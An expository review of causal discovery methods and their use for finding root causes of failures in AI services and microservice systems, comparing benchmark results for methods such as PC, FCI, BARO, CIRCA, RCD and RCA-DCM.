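# Causal discovery from incident data: can it explain why AI systems fail?

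## Causal discovery and what it needs from incident records

Causal discovery means inferring cause and effect from recorded data. An algorithm takes a table with a row for each case and a column for each measured variable, and returns a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Researchers in genomics, epidemiology and neuroscience use such methods where an experiment would be too expensive, too slow or unethical.

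Companies that run AI systems patch them after failures, then see them fail again in slightly different ways, and after a year they have a large collection of records. Some of these are telemetry, the measurements that a running system stores automatically, whether or not anything is going wrong. The rest are incident reports, which people write or code after an incident, an event in which the system caused harm or nearly did. Can an algorithm use these records to work out why the system fails?

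Asking why AI systems fail can mean asking what causes failures across many incidents or what caused a single failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) illustrates the difference with a particular drought that caused a particular famine and the general claim that drowsy driving causes crashes. Discovery algorithms deal with general claims. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines start from particular events in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, a book that laid down much of the field's theory, but they point out that someone has to sort events into types before anyone can estimate a probability. Their variables then describe populations of cases.

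Inferring the cause of a single incident from population-level patterns is harder than it looks. Suppose a customer-service assistant failed to give a correct answer because a time limit cut its reply off halfway, but the model was about to get the answer wrong anyway. A graph learned from a million requests might correctly contain arrows into "wrong answer" from both slow responses and model version, and still not show which one caused this failure. The obvious test is to ask whether the answer would have been right without the delay, but it fails in cases like this, which philosophers call preemption. The answer would have been wrong either way, so the test wrongly rules out the delay as a cause.

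The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates the same structure with two children throwing rocks at a window, and gives a fix based on a proposal by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. The fix is to hold the backup cause in its actual state, which here means that the bad reply was never finished, and then remove the delay. The failure disappears, so the delay was its cause. The entry adds that no analysis of this kind has yet matched people's intuitions in every case. Explaining a single failure therefore requires a causal graph, the facts of that case, and a rule for combining them, and the discovery algorithm supplies only the graph.

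### Graphs, independence and two assumptions

A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, with no loops. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) explains each arrow as a claim about an experiment. An arrow from latency (the time a request takes) to wrong answers means that if engineers raised latency and held every other variable fixed, the share of wrong answers would change, but raising the share of wrong answers would not change latency. In *Causal inference in statistics*, Pearl (2009) stresses the missing arrows, because omitting an arrow is a claim that there is no influence, while including one only allows for an influence, of whatever strength the data suggest.

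With only records to go on, an algorithm has to work from conditional independence. Two variables X and Y are independent given a third, Z, when

$$P(X,Y\mid Z)=P(X\mid Z)\,P(Y\mid Z).$$

Once Z is known, learning X does not help predict Y. This is a fact about frequencies that anyone with enough data can check. Inferring causal arrows from it requires two assumptions.

The causal Markov condition holds that, given its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything else in the graph except its own downstream effects. Spirtes and colleagues illustrate the idea with a child who catches chickenpox. Once she has the virus, whether she gets the rash no longer depends on whether she caught it at daycare or at a playgroup. It follows that the probability of any complete row in the table is a product of small pieces, one for each variable given its direct causes (written $pa_i$, for "parents"):

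$$P(v_1,\dots,v_n)=\prod_i P(v_i\mid pa_i).$$

Faithfulness is the converse. It rules out independences that arise by coincidence, so that every independence in the data reflects the shape of the graph:

$$X \perp\!\!\!\perp Y \mid S \text{ in the data}\;\Rightarrow\; S \text{ separates } X \text{ from } Y \text{ in the graph}.$$

A set of variables S separates X from Y when it blocks every path between them. An intermediate variable in S usually blocks the path it is on. The exception is a collider, a variable that two arrows on the path point to. A collider blocks the path by default, and conditioning on it or on anything downstream of it opens the path. Pearl gives the example of two independent coin tosses. If a witness reports that at least one coin came up tails, the tosses become dependent, because seeing heads on one coin means the other must be tails.

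Faithfulness fails when two influences cancel exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal models cites a proof by Spirtes and colleagues that in linear systems the parameter values that produce such a cancellation have measure zero, which roughly means that a random draw would never hit them. That is reassuring for genes but perhaps less so for data centres, because many online services run an autoscaler, a program that adds servers when traffic rises to keep latency level. Load then raises latency directly and lowers it through the added servers, so the better the autoscaler works, the less related load and latency appear.

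### The PC algorithm, step by step

A hypothetical AI service logs each request's latency, the load (how much traffic the service was carrying), which version of the model answered, and whether the answer was wrong. In this example, heavy load and the newer, larger model version both slow requests down. When slow requests run into a time limit, the service cuts the reply short, and truncated replies are often wrong. Load and version affect whether answers are wrong only through latency, and the service assigns versions without regard to load. The causal structure is therefore load → latency ← version, and latency → wrong answers.

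The PC algorithm, which Spirtes and colleagues set out, sees only the log. On a graph of this shape, which Glymour and colleagues use as their own illustration with letters for variables, it runs like this:

1. Draw a line between every pair of variables. Four variables give six lines.
2. Test each pair for plain independence. Load and version are independent, so delete the line between them.
3. Test the remaining pairs given one other variable. Given latency, load does nothing to predict wrong answers, and neither does version. Delete both of those lines. Three are left, all meeting at latency.
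4. Repeat with two conditioning variables, then three, for as long as there are enough neighbours to condition on. Here no more lines fall.
5. Look for colliders. Load and version both touch latency, do not touch each other, and came apart in step 2 without any conditioning on latency. Had latency been their common cause, or a link in a chain between them, they would have been dependent in that test. So both arrows must point into latency.
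6. Fill in the rest by elimination. If the last arrow ran from wrong answers to latency, latency would be a collider between load and wrong answers, and step 3 has already excluded that. So it runs from latency to wrong answers.

PC has recovered all three arrows from records alone, with no experiment or expert. It also works in a more realistic case where the new model gives worse answers directly as well as through latency, which adds a fourth arrow from version to wrong answers. Load and wrong answers are now independent only given both latency and version, so step 4 is needed. PC can direct the extra arrow because version already leads to wrong answers through latency, and an arrow from wrong answers back to version would create a loop, which is not allowed.

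Now take the log from a quarter in which the service ran a single model version. The version column is constant and drops out. PC deletes the line between load and wrong answers, as before, and then it is stuck, because the collider that oriented everything has gone. Three graphs fit equally well:

- load → latency → wrong answers
- load ← latency ← wrong answers
- load ← latency → wrong answers

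The graphs imply exactly the same independences, so they belong to the same Markov equivalence class. Collecting ten times as many requests of the same kind would not shrink that class, but knowing the order of events would help. Spirtes and colleagues recommend using time order wherever it is available. If the service measures load when a request arrives, before any latency exists, only the first graph remains possible. Telemetry usually has timestamps precise enough to establish this order, but an incident report may have only a date.

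PC is also brittle, because a few mistaken tests can cause errors well beyond the pairs of variables tested. Spirtes and colleagues warn that the orienting steps are in practice much less reliable than the deleting ones. In the four-variable example, suppose the new version handled so few requests that the test misses its effect on latency. PC then deletes the line between version and latency. All three arrows are lost, because version is no longer connected to anything and load, latency and wrong answers return to the three-way tie.

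### Hidden common causes

PC's guarantee depends on four conditions: the measured variables include all their common causes, the same causal relations hold in every case, faithfulness holds, and the statistical tests give correct results. Spirtes and colleagues acknowledge that real data often don't meet these conditions. In failure records, a missing common cause is probably the most serious violation.

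Suppose the engineers release new versions at night, when traffic is low. The hour of the day is then a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables vary together though neither causes the other. If the log has no column for the hour, step 2 finds load and version dependent and keeps a false line between them. Step 5 then fails too, because it relied on the absence of that line. PC returns four lines with no arrowheads, which are compatible with eight different graphs. If the hour is added as a fifth column, the false line disappears and all three true arrows return.

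Fast Causal Inference (FCI) extends PC and does not require every common cause to have been measured. It begins with similar deletions but records more detail at the ends of each line. An end can be an arrowhead, a tail, or a small circle for "undetermined". A line with arrowheads at both ends means that there is at least one hidden common cause.

FCI can sometimes detect a common cause that nobody recorded. Suppose latency has no effect on wrong answers, but a faulty chip that isn't recorded in any log both slows requests and corrupts replies. Load affects only latency, and the difficulty of the question affects only whether the answer is wrong. In the data, latency and wrong answers are associated, yet load is independent of wrong answers and difficulty is independent of latency. If latency caused wrong answers, load would predict them, and if wrong answers caused latency, difficulty would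 predict latency. Neither happens, so something unmeasured must drive both. FCI can also sometimes rule out a hidden common cause. It does so for latency and wrong answers in the original example, because with such a cause present, load and wrong answers would not have become independent given latency. Often, though, it can't decide either way and leaves the circles in place.

FCI's double-headed arrow, which marks a hidden common cause, is compatible with Pearl's view that statistical methods alone can neither detect nor correct confounding. Pearl holds that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observation cannot test, and he names faithfulness as the one that discovery algorithms use. The arrow is therefore only as reliable as that assumption, which can fail in cases like the autoscaler.

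### Scores, noise and time

Other methods search for the graph differently. Score-based methods give each candidate graph a mark for how well it fits the data and subtract a penalty for complexity. A common choice is the Bayesian Information Criterion,

$$\mathrm{BIC}=\log L-\tfrac{k}{2}\log n,$$

where L is the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting version of the graph, k the number of free parameters and n the number of cases. There are far too many graphs to score them all, so a hill-climbing program starts from one graph, often an empty one, tries every single addition, deletion or reversal of an arrow, keeps the change that raises the score most, and stops when no change helps. It can stop on a foothill.

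The usual scores rate all graphs in the same equivalence class equally. When a hill-climbing search outputs one fully directed graph, the direction of some arrows therefore comes from the search order rather than the data, and the output doesn't show which ones. Spirtes and colleagues criticized two older statistical packages for breaking ties arbitrarily, arguing that a procedure misleads its user if it shows only one of several answers that fit equally well. Greedy Equivalence Search avoids this problem by moving between equivalence classes instead of individual graphs. It reaches the same class as PC in large samples, according to Glymour and colleagues, and like PC it does not account for hidden confounders.

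LiNGAM, short for "linear, non-Gaussian, acyclic model", uses noise to distinguish between causal graphs in the same equivalence class. For example, one can fit a straight line that predicts latency from load, and another that predicts load from latency. If the relation is linear and the random disturbances are not bell-shaped, the leftover errors are independent of the predictor only in the causal direction. Two columns of numbers are then enough to tell cause from effect, provided no confounder links them. Latency has suitably lopsided noise, with a long tail of very slow requests. But incident reports consist mostly of categories, such as whether an answer was wrong. For discrete variables, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports a theorem that, without assumptions about the form of the mechanism, nobody can infer more than the equivalence class.

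Granger methods are for time series and ask a narrower question, whether the past of one series improves the prediction of another beyond what the second series' own past already provides. The analyst fits

$$y_t=\sum_i a_i\,y_{t-i}+\sum_i b_i\,x_{t-i}+e_t$$

and tests whether all the coefficients $b_i$ are zero. If they are not, x "Granger-causes" y. The name promises more than the test delivers. A surge of traffic that raises processor use at once and errors a minute later will make processor use Granger-cause errors, even if it has no effect on them. The sampling rate matters a great deal as well. Glymour and colleagues call the method very accurate when measurements come at the same pace as the effects travel and no confounder is present, and very sensitive to averaging or thinning of the series. A monitoring system that stores one-minute averages of a queue that fills up in two seconds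 has thrown the order of events away.

Engineers have little guidance for choosing among these methods. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026) argues that the field has many algorithms and many assumptions under which they work, but lacks principles for picking one. Some methods beat their rivals on benchmarks that violate the methods' own assumptions, and current theory cannot explain why. A recent shortcut is to ask a language model to infer causal links from the variable names. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) objects that such a model learned to predict patterns in text, which is not the same as having evidence about causal relations. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) proposes adjusting a method on a declared family of problems for which the correct answers are available, and acknowledges the burden of obtaining those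 answers. Software engineers can obtain them more easily than most scientists because they can break a test system on purpose.

### What an intervention adds

To intervene on a variable is to set it from outside and watch what changes. Pearl writes the result as $P(Y\mid do(X=x))$, as distinct from $P(Y\mid X=x)$, the frequency of Y among cases where X merely happened to equal x. With night-time releases the two differ. The new version's observed error rate is flattered by quiet servers, and the rate under $do(\text{version}=\text{new})$ is what users would see if everyone got it at all hours. In the graph, the intervention erases every arrow into the variable that someone has set. In the formula, it strikes out that variable's own factor and leaves the rest alone:

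$$P(\text{load},\text{latency},\text{wrong}\mid do(\text{version}=v))=P(\text{load})\,P(\text{latency}\mid\text{load},v)\,P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{latency}).$$

Assigning requests to versions by coin flip achieves the same thing physically, because the hour of the day then doesn't affect which version answers.

One experiment also breaks the three-way tie from the single-version log. Add an artificial delay to some requests. If wrong answers rise and load stays put, the graph is load → latency → wrong answers. If load moves and wrong answers do not, the arrows run the other way, and if both move, latency is the common cause. (Nobody expects an artificial delay to change the traffic, but an algorithm working from unlabelled columns has no such expectations.)

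When experiments are expensive, causal discovery can at least help researchers choose which to run first. Glymour and colleagues describe a project on the genes that affect flowering time in a small plant, *Arabidopsis thaliana*, with measurements of 21,326 genes in only 47 samples. The researchers ran PC on a hundred random halves of the data and ranked the genes by estimated effect. Five of the top 25 were already established causes. Nine of the other twenty had mutants that were available and healthy enough to test, and four of those nine affected flowering time. That is a good result for so few samples, but the other five were not confirmed, and the researchers had to grow the plants to find out which genes those were.

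### What the records must contain

Before anyone runs these methods on records of AI failures, the records need to have four properties.

- They must cover non-failures as well as failures. In a file of incidents alone the failure column is constant, so no test can connect anything to it. Such a file also conditions on a common effect. Among failed requests, load and model version can look related for the same reason that the two coins did. The uneventful cases supply the exposure as well, meaning the amount of use against which to count failures.
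- They must include the relevant variables. Spirtes and colleagues are blunt that their algorithms offer no help in selecting them. One column that is easy to forget is which system or population each row came from. They quote the statistician Udny Yule, who showed in 1903 that a trait which neither men nor women inherit can appear heritable once the records of both sexes are in one table. A database that pools chatbots with delivery robots invites the same mistake.
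- There must be enough cases. The guarantees for PC and its relatives concern the limit of infinite data, and Glymour and colleagues note that they generally come without error probabilities for finite samples. Rerunning the algorithm on random resamples is a useful check in one direction only: an output that changes from run to run deserves no trust, but a stable one can still be wrong.
- The coding must be consistent and fine enough. If a form records latency only as "normal" or "slow", load will still help to predict wrong answers among the slow requests, because heavier load means slower ones within that group. PC will then keep a direct line from load to wrong answers that does not exist. If two teams draw the boundary for "slow" in different places, the column partly records which team filled in the form.

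## Cloud service failures with known causes

Many large websites run as microservices, dozens or hundreds of small programs that each do one job and call one another over a network. When one program runs out of memory, the programs that depend on it slow down, and alarms soon go off across the system. Engineers can take several hours to work out which program to fix if they don't have an automated tool, according to Pham, Ha and Zhang (2024) in *Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference*.

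Cloud service failures probably give causal discovery its best chance of success. Monitoring software can measure every service once a second, in normal operation and during failures, so ten minutes of telemetry make 600 rows. Each column means the same thing in every row. Most importantly, researchers can know which service is the root cause because they inject the fault themselves, for example by running a program that hogs a server's processor. A method that can't find an injected fault in these records is unlikely to work on a few hundred written incident reports.

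Pham and colleagues used three demonstration applications that are popular in this field: Sock Shop, a small online store with 15 services; Online Boutique, another small store with 12; and Train Ticket, a railway booking site with 64. While simulated customers used the sites, the researchers introduced five kinds of fault (an overloaded processor, a memory leak, a busy disk, network delay and lost packets) into five services of each application. They repeated each combination of fault and service five times, which gave 125 failures per application.

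### From a graph to a suspect

Causal discovery returns a graph, but an engineer needs the name of a service. Most of the early methods therefore work in two steps. They run PC, FCI, a Granger method or LiNGAM on the telemetry from around the failure, and then score the nodes of the resulting graph to get a root-cause ranking, an ordered list of suspects. PageRank gives a node a high score if many arrows from other high-scoring nodes lead into it. A random walk wanders from node to node and counts how often it lands on each. (Since a root cause is where arrows start, either program has to follow the arrows backwards, from effect to cause.)

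Causal theory does not imply that the most visited node is the root cause. Ikram, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Root Cause Analysis of Failures from Partial Causal Structures*, call many of these scores arbitrary. They also object that PC often leaves lines without a direction, and that researchers then pick directions arbitrarily to give the ranking program a fully directed graph.

The alternative is to treat the failure itself as an intervention. In the AI service where load raises latency and latency raises the share of wrong answers, a disk fault would make requests take longer at any given load, so the mechanism that produces latency would have changed. Wrong answers would become more common too, but at any given latency they would be as common as before. Only the latency mechanism would have changed, so the fault would have entered at latency.

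To turn this into a test, stack the rows from before and after the failure and add a column F, which is 0 before and 1 after. A variable X whose mechanism did not change satisfies

$$P(X\mid pa(X),F=0)=P(X\mid pa(X),F=1),$$

which means that X is independent of F given its direct causes. The root causes are the variables that fail this test, or in graph terms, the variables to which F has an arrow. Researchers call such a failure a soft intervention, because it alters how a variable responds to its causes without cutting the arrows from them. The test is one way to get from a causal graph to the cause of a single failure.

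Two well-known methods apply it. RCD splits the metrics (the measured columns) into small groups so that it doesn't have to learn the whole graph. It runs a variant of PC on each group together with F and keeps the metrics that it can't separate from F. It then pools the remaining metrics and repeats the process. CIRCA starts from a graph that engineers build from their knowledge of which services call which. It fits a regression that predicts each metric from its direct causes in normal operation, then ranks the metrics by how far they differ from the prediction after the failure.

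Other methods ignore causal structure. NSigma takes each metric's mean and standard deviation from before the failure and looks for the largest $|x-\mu|/\sigma$ afterwards. BARO does much the same with the median and interquartile range, which a few outliers hardly affect, and also estimates from the data when the failure began. Both rank the metrics by how much they moved. In principle this should often go wrong, because the metrics of a service downstream of the fault can move more than those of the faulty service.

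### Results against random choice

Pham and colleagues first checked how well nine discovery methods recover a graph. An injected fault reveals the true root cause but not the true graph, so for this part they simulated data from known graphs with 10 or 50 variables. They scored each result with

$$F1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}},$$

where precision is the share of drawn arrows that are real and recall is the share of real arrows that the method drew. They give the range as 0.1 to 0.54, though their table includes a few scores as low as 0.04. PC and FCI did best overall. On one set of 10-variable graphs PC scored 0.75 for finding the right lines, but only 0.45 once the arrowheads had to be right as well, which fits Spirtes and colleagues' warning that the orienting steps are the unreliable part. On the 50-variable version it scored 0.30.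 PCMCI, an extension of PC for time series, made 986 errors on a graph that has 100 arrows.

The researchers then compared 21 ranking methods on the injected faults, along with a program that picks suspects at random. Their score, Avg@5, is the share of failures for which the right service appears among a method's top k suspects, averaged over k from 1 to 5. A random ordering of N services scores about 3/N, which is 0.25 for Online Boutique. Most of the methods that learn a full graph and then apply PageRank or a random walk did no better or only slightly better than this. Pham and colleagues drew the same conclusion from the scores in three earlier papers. They believe nobody had included a random baseline before.

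The scores for processor faults in Train Ticket show how far apart the methods are:

| Method | Causal graph | Exact start time | Start time 60 seconds late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | none | 0.07 | not used |
| PC with PageRank | learned | 0.07 | not used |
| RCD | learned in part | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| CIRCA | learned with PC | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| NSigma | none | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| BARO | none | 0.90 | 0.81 |

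CIRCA had to use a graph from PC here because Pham and colleagues had no call graph. On Train Ticket, CIRCA took about an hour per failure, PC with PageRank took about two minutes, and BARO took a hundredth of a second.

The last column of the table matters in practice because a monitoring system that takes one reading a minute can easily misplace the start of a failure by a minute. If the analyst sets the start too late, the first minute of trouble counts as normal operation. That inflates the "normal" mean and standard deviation, so nothing afterwards looks unusual. BARO's results get only slightly worse because it uses the median, which barely changes.

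Part of the negative result is weaker than it looks. Pham and colleagues released their code as RCAEval, now a widely used benchmark. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) reports that RCAEval's random-walk program does not use the causal graph. This probably explains why, in the 2024 results, the random walk has exactly the same five scores on Sock Shop whether the graph came from PC, a Granger method or LiNGAM. Those scores are therefore not evidence about causal discovery. PageRank does use the graph, and its scores on Train Ticket are about as bad.

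The winning method, BARO, is a chapter of Pham's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems*, as are RCAEval and the 2024 comparison. This makes reruns by other people more valuable, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

Results on simulated data hint that BARO does so well because some faults cause large surges. On small graphs from the simulator that CIRCA's developers wrote, BARO scored 0.92 and RCD 0.28. On small graphs from the simulator that RCD's developers wrote, RCD scored 0.89 and BARO 0.22. RCD's simulator creates a fault by changing a variable's conditional probabilities, which does not necessarily cause a surge. In the demonstration applications, an overloaded processor shows up as a very large surge in that service's processor use, so a method that picks the biggest surge will be right without using any causal information.

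### When the faulty service is also the loudest

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorted 737 failures from existing public benchmarks by where the symptoms appeared. In 68% of them, only the service with the injected fault showed a pronounced symptom, which makes the cause easy to find. In 18%, no service did. In the remaining 14%, another service showed a stronger symptom than the faulty one. Tracing causes backwards ought to help most in those cases.

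Fang and colleagues then wrote SimpleRCA, a deliberately crude program. It raises an alert when a metric goes beyond a threshold such as three standard deviations, when a service's slow requests take, for example, three times as long as usual, or when its log fills up with words like "ERROR". It then picks the service with the most alerts as the likely cause. On one Train Ticket benchmark, it ranked the right service first in 93% of failures, compared with 87% for the method published by the benchmark's developers. On the later releases of RCAEval, it outperformed BARO in all six comparisons. It scored lower than some trained models, 0.81 against 0.99 in one case, though Fang and colleagues attribute that gap to patterns shared by the training and test data.

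Their own benchmark is harder. They ran a 50-service version of Train Ticket under constantly varying traffic and injected 9,152 faults of 31 types, including killed programs, corrupted network packets and wrong clocks. They kept an injection only if it made requests fail or slow down measurably, so that users would have noticed. Only 1,430 injections, of 25 types, met this criterion. Some of the rest targeted code that the simulated customers never ran. Others applied stress that was too weak to matter, or so strong that the operating system killed the program causing it.

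This filter makes sense for testing root-cause rankings, but it keeps only the faults that caused failures. The 7,722 harmless injections would be just as informative about what makes a system fail in general, since they record faults that the system tolerated.

Fang and colleagues tuned 11 published methods for the new data, but on average the methods still ranked the right service first in only 21% of failures. The best method, MicroRCA, reached 37%, just ahead of BARO at 36%. MicroRCA uses a graph of which services depend on which, rather than one that an algorithm inferred from the measurements. CausalRCA, which does learn its graph, scored 22% and took 15 minutes per failure. SimpleRCA fell to 28%, although it had the right service among its top five in 80% of failures, more often than any other method.

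A random guess among 50 services would be right 2% of the time, so most of these methods are detecting some useful signal. But BARO no longer has a huge lead, and no causal method has gained one. Some faults, including wrong clocks and misdirected name lookups, caused nearly every method to fail. Methods that look for an increase in events had trouble when a program was killed, because a stopped program produces no events and they treat that absence as normal operation.

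### The 2026 audit

Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, reran 16 methods on 778 failures in 11 subsystems. The failures come from three families of benchmark: RCAEval; PetShop, which has four traffic scenarios; and OpenRCA, which covers a bank, a telecoms system and two deployments of an online market. They scored the methods mostly by top-1 accuracy, the share of failures for which a method's first suspect is right.

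Tests on the first release of RCAEval confirmed BARO's lead. BARO beat the other four published methods on all three applications, with top-1 accuracies of 0.74 on Online Boutique, 0.85 on Sock Shop and 0.56 on Train Ticket. Its lead therefore did not depend on its own developers running the comparison.

On the second release, which has the same three applications but new failures, BARO's accuracy fell to 0.14 on Online Boutique and 0.07 on Sock Shop. The new release also recorded disk and socket activity for every service, and BARO ranked the database's disk activity first in 158 of the 180 failures on those two applications, whatever the fault was. The right service was usually still in its top three. A method that looks for the biggest change depends heavily on which metrics are recorded, and a few extra metrics were enough to move the right answer out of first place.

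Choosing a different file had almost as large an effect. For Sock Shop and Train Ticket, the first release contains two tables per failure, a raw export with about 400 to 1,400 columns and a reduced table with about 60 to 240. The documentation matches the reduced table, but the program in the release reads the raw one. With the raw tables, BARO's score drops from 0.85 to 0.20 on Sock Shop and from 0.56 to 0.12 on Train Ticket. CIRCA's score drops to 0.20 on Sock Shop and to zero on Train Ticket. RCD hardly changes, so it overtakes CIRCA on both applications. Hu and colleagues used the raw tables at first, and noticed the mistake only because their scores for BARO didn't match the published ones.

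Two software failures were harder to spot. CausalRCA calls a function that a newer version of a library no longer contains. The program catches the resulting error and returns the columns in their file order, which looks like any other ranking. This happened in all 30 cases that Hu and colleagues tested with the newer library. A duplicated column heading in 50 of the 125 Online Boutique files had the same effect on CIRCA, whose accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.67 when the team removed the duplicates. RCAEval's maintainers have since fixed both problems. Comparing each ranking with the column order would have caught them, and is probably a good first check for anyone who runs these tools on their own incidents.

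The audit's main concern is that a method can lead overall but trail on individual subsystems, which happened in seven of 23 head-to-head comparisons between published methods. The lead held on every subsystem in 14 of the 15 comparisons where it was larger than its own variation between subsystems, but in only two of the eight where it was smaller. Leaderboards usually report the size of a lead but not this variation, and readers can't easily work it out themselves. Hu and colleagues examined 23 papers and could reach the releases of 21, none of which included case-by-case results for every method in the paper's main comparison.

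Their scores also allow a rough estimate of what a causal graph adds. One of the simple rules they included picks the metric that deviates most from normal, measured in standard deviations. CIRCA also looks for a large deviation, but only after subtracting what a metric's direct causes would predict. Averaged over the three RCAEval applications, CIRCA scores 0.57 and the simple rule 0.56 on the first release. On the second, CIRCA scores 0.66 and the simple rule 0.68. It is hard to see any benefit from the graph in these scores, although the two programs differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the graph's effect.

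CIRCA does better on PetShop, where it scores 0.45 and the same simple rule scores 0.25. But PetShop's own baseline, which ranks possible causes by correlation, scores 0.64, higher than every published method in the audit.

### Half an hour of telemetry and no start time

RCAEval provides the time the fault began, but OpenRCA provides neither that time nor a period known to be normal. In OpenRCA, a program gets a half-hour window and has to name the faulty component, the kind of fault and the time it began, or some of these.

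Gopal and Krishnan examined 70 failures from one of the two online-market deployments. At one reading a minute, a half-hour window gives about 30 rows. The container measurements alone (containers are the packages in which the services run) had some 2,500 columns, which cleaning reduced to 640. That is very little data for conditional-independence tests, with about 20 times as many variables as cases. The failures were also close together, with a median gap of under 27 minutes between injections. Of the 70 failures, 26 shared a window with another one, so the supposedly normal part of a window may contain the end of an earlier fault.

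To give the discovery methods a fair chance, Gopal and Krishnan told them whether the fault was in a server, a container or a service, and supplied only the matching measurements. They also ran a control with no graph, which ranks components by their largest deviation within the window. These are the shares of failures for which the right component was among the top three suspects:

| Method | Right component in the top three |
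|---|---|
| Largest deviation, no graph | 64% |
| FCI with PageRank | 53% |
| PC with PageRank | 47% |
| Granger with PageRank | 46% |
| LiNGAM with PageRank | 40% |
| Chance | 34.5% |

All four methods beat chance, so the graphs contain some information here, but the methods still do worse than using no graph. Much of the accuracy comes from the hint about where to look. Without it, the control's accuracy falls to 14%, which is close to guessing.

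BARO also does badly. When Gopal and Krishnan ran it using the middle of the window as the start time, it had the right component in its top three for only 11% of failures, compared with 24% for NSigma. With the true start time, the figures rise to 20% and 30%. In Hu and colleagues' audit, no method scored above 0.25 on any part of OpenRCA, even with credit for partly correct answers.

Knowledge from earlier incidents helped more. Gopal and Krishnan took diagnosed failures from one market deployment and had a language model write rules for distinguishing kinds of fault. They gave these rules to a language-model agent investigating failures in the other deployment. Its share of completely correct answers rose from 14% to 36%. Both deployments have the same layout and the same list of possible faults, so it is unclear how well such rules would work on systems where these differ.

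### Newer causal methods

Researchers who work on causal methods have answers to all this. Three recent answers come from people connected with RCD, and Hu and colleagues' audit covers none of the three.

Ikram and colleagues argue that earlier methods waste the time before the failure. An RCD-style analysis starts once something has broken, when there are few rows of abnormal data and little time to analyze them. Their method, RCG, learns what it can of the graph during normal operation, from what may be weeks of data. The result is usually an equivalence class with some edges undirected, and RCG uses it without needing every edge directed.

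They show what a graph is worth in the simplest case, where the graph is complete and there is one root cause. If a variable's distribution has not changed since the failure began, then neither that variable nor anything upstream of it is the root cause. If it has changed, the root cause is either that variable or something upstream of it. So each test eliminates a whole section of the graph, rather as in a game of twenty questions. The number of tests needed in the worst case grows in proportion to

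$$\log_2 n + d\,\log_{1+d} n,$$

where n is the number of variables and d the largest number of arrows at any one of them. For Train Ticket's 212 metrics and a d of 5 the expression comes to about 23, against 212 for testing the metrics one by one.

When the graph is partial and there are several root causes, RCG first uses the changes after the failure to orient more of the graph's lines. It then ranks each variable by how strongly it still depends on F once the variables that should separate the two are held fixed. The theory assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that a version of faithfulness holds. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (Rahman, Lee and colleagues, 2026) later tested RCG with the real call graph as input. RCG's top-1 accuracy was 0.54 on Sock Shop and 0.71 on Online Boutique, well above RCD's 0.38 and 0.49. BARO did better than RCG on Sock Shop (0.74) but worse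 on Online Boutique (0.62).

*Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Microservices via Bayesian Root Cause Discovery* (Lee, Zhou and Kocaoglu, ICML 2026) introduces a method that also starts from an equivalence class of graphs learned before the failure. The method samples graphs from the class instead of settling on one, and calculates the probability of each candidate root cause given the failure data. Lee and colleagues prove that it converges on the right answer as data accumulate, and give bounds for finite samples. They report state-of-the-art accuracy on Online Boutique, Sock Shop and PetShop, including when there are few readings from the failure itself.

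Sampling graphs from an equivalence class accounts for arrows whose direction the data can't settle, but not for missing or false lines, because every graph in the class has the same lines. Pham and colleagues' scores suggest such errors are common. With 50 variables, no method scored above 0.48, even when the scoring ignored direction. An equivalence class of this kind also can't represent a hidden common cause.

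Rahman and colleagues address hidden common causes. These causes are a problem if the disk fault occurs in a service that also has the unrecorded faulty chip, which slows some requests and corrupts their answers. Before the disk fails, slow requests are often due to the chip, so their answers are often wrong. Afterward, most slow requests are due to the disk, and their answers are correct. The share of wrong answers at a given latency changes, even though the mechanism that produces them does not. A method like RCD will therefore list wrong answers as a root cause alongside latency.

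Independence tests can't resolve this, but another kind of constraint sometimes can. Suppose that the failure affects answers only through latency. When latency x and answer y can each take only two values (fast or slow, right or wrong), the data must then satisfy

$$p_{\text{before}}(x,y)+p_{\text{after}}(x,\bar{y})\le 1$$

for every x and y. Here each p is the share of requests with that combination, before or after the failure began, and $\bar{y}$ is the opposite answer to y. The reason is that, for any given request, the hidden causes determine whether a slow reply would be right or wrong. Requests whose slow reply would be right and requests whose slow reply would be wrong are separate groups, and together they can't exceed 100%. If 70% of requests were slow and right before the failure, and 60% are slow and wrong after it, then the fault must have acted on the answers directly.

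Real systems have many such constraints, and most are difficult to write down. Rahman and colleagues' method, RCA-DCM, avoids this by testing each variable in turn. For each test, it trains a set of neural networks, arranged like the causal graph, to reproduce the data from both before and after the failure. Every mechanism except the tested variable's may change between the two. If the networks can't fit both data sets, that variable's mechanism must have changed, so the variable is a root cause. The method guarantees that the variables it identifies are root causes, but it can miss others. The guarantee requires the true graph, including where hidden common causes act, and networks flexible enough to represent the real mechanisms.

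The clearest test used a light tunnel, a laboratory device whose causal graph is known from physics. Rahman and colleagues removed the true root cause from the data, making it a hidden common cause of the variables it acts on, and tested whether each method could identify all of those variables. RCA-DCM found exactly the right set in 85% or 87% of cases (the paper gives both figures), compared with 73% for the best competitor. Its extra machinery helped only when the root cause was hidden. When the root cause was visible, RCA-DCM was right in 88% of cases and RCG in all of them.

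RCA-DCM had the highest top-1 accuracy on the cloud applications, scoring 0.88 on Sock Shop and 0.78 on Online Boutique. NSigma was second on Sock Shop with 0.75, and RCG was second on Online Boutique with 0.71. The gap on Online Boutique is too small to be statistically significant on 125 failures. BARO's scores in this comparison look low. Hu and colleagues, apparently using the same failures, got 0.85 and 0.74 for BARO, which would put RCA-DCM only three or four points ahead. The comparison did not include Train Ticket, where the learned graphs did worst.

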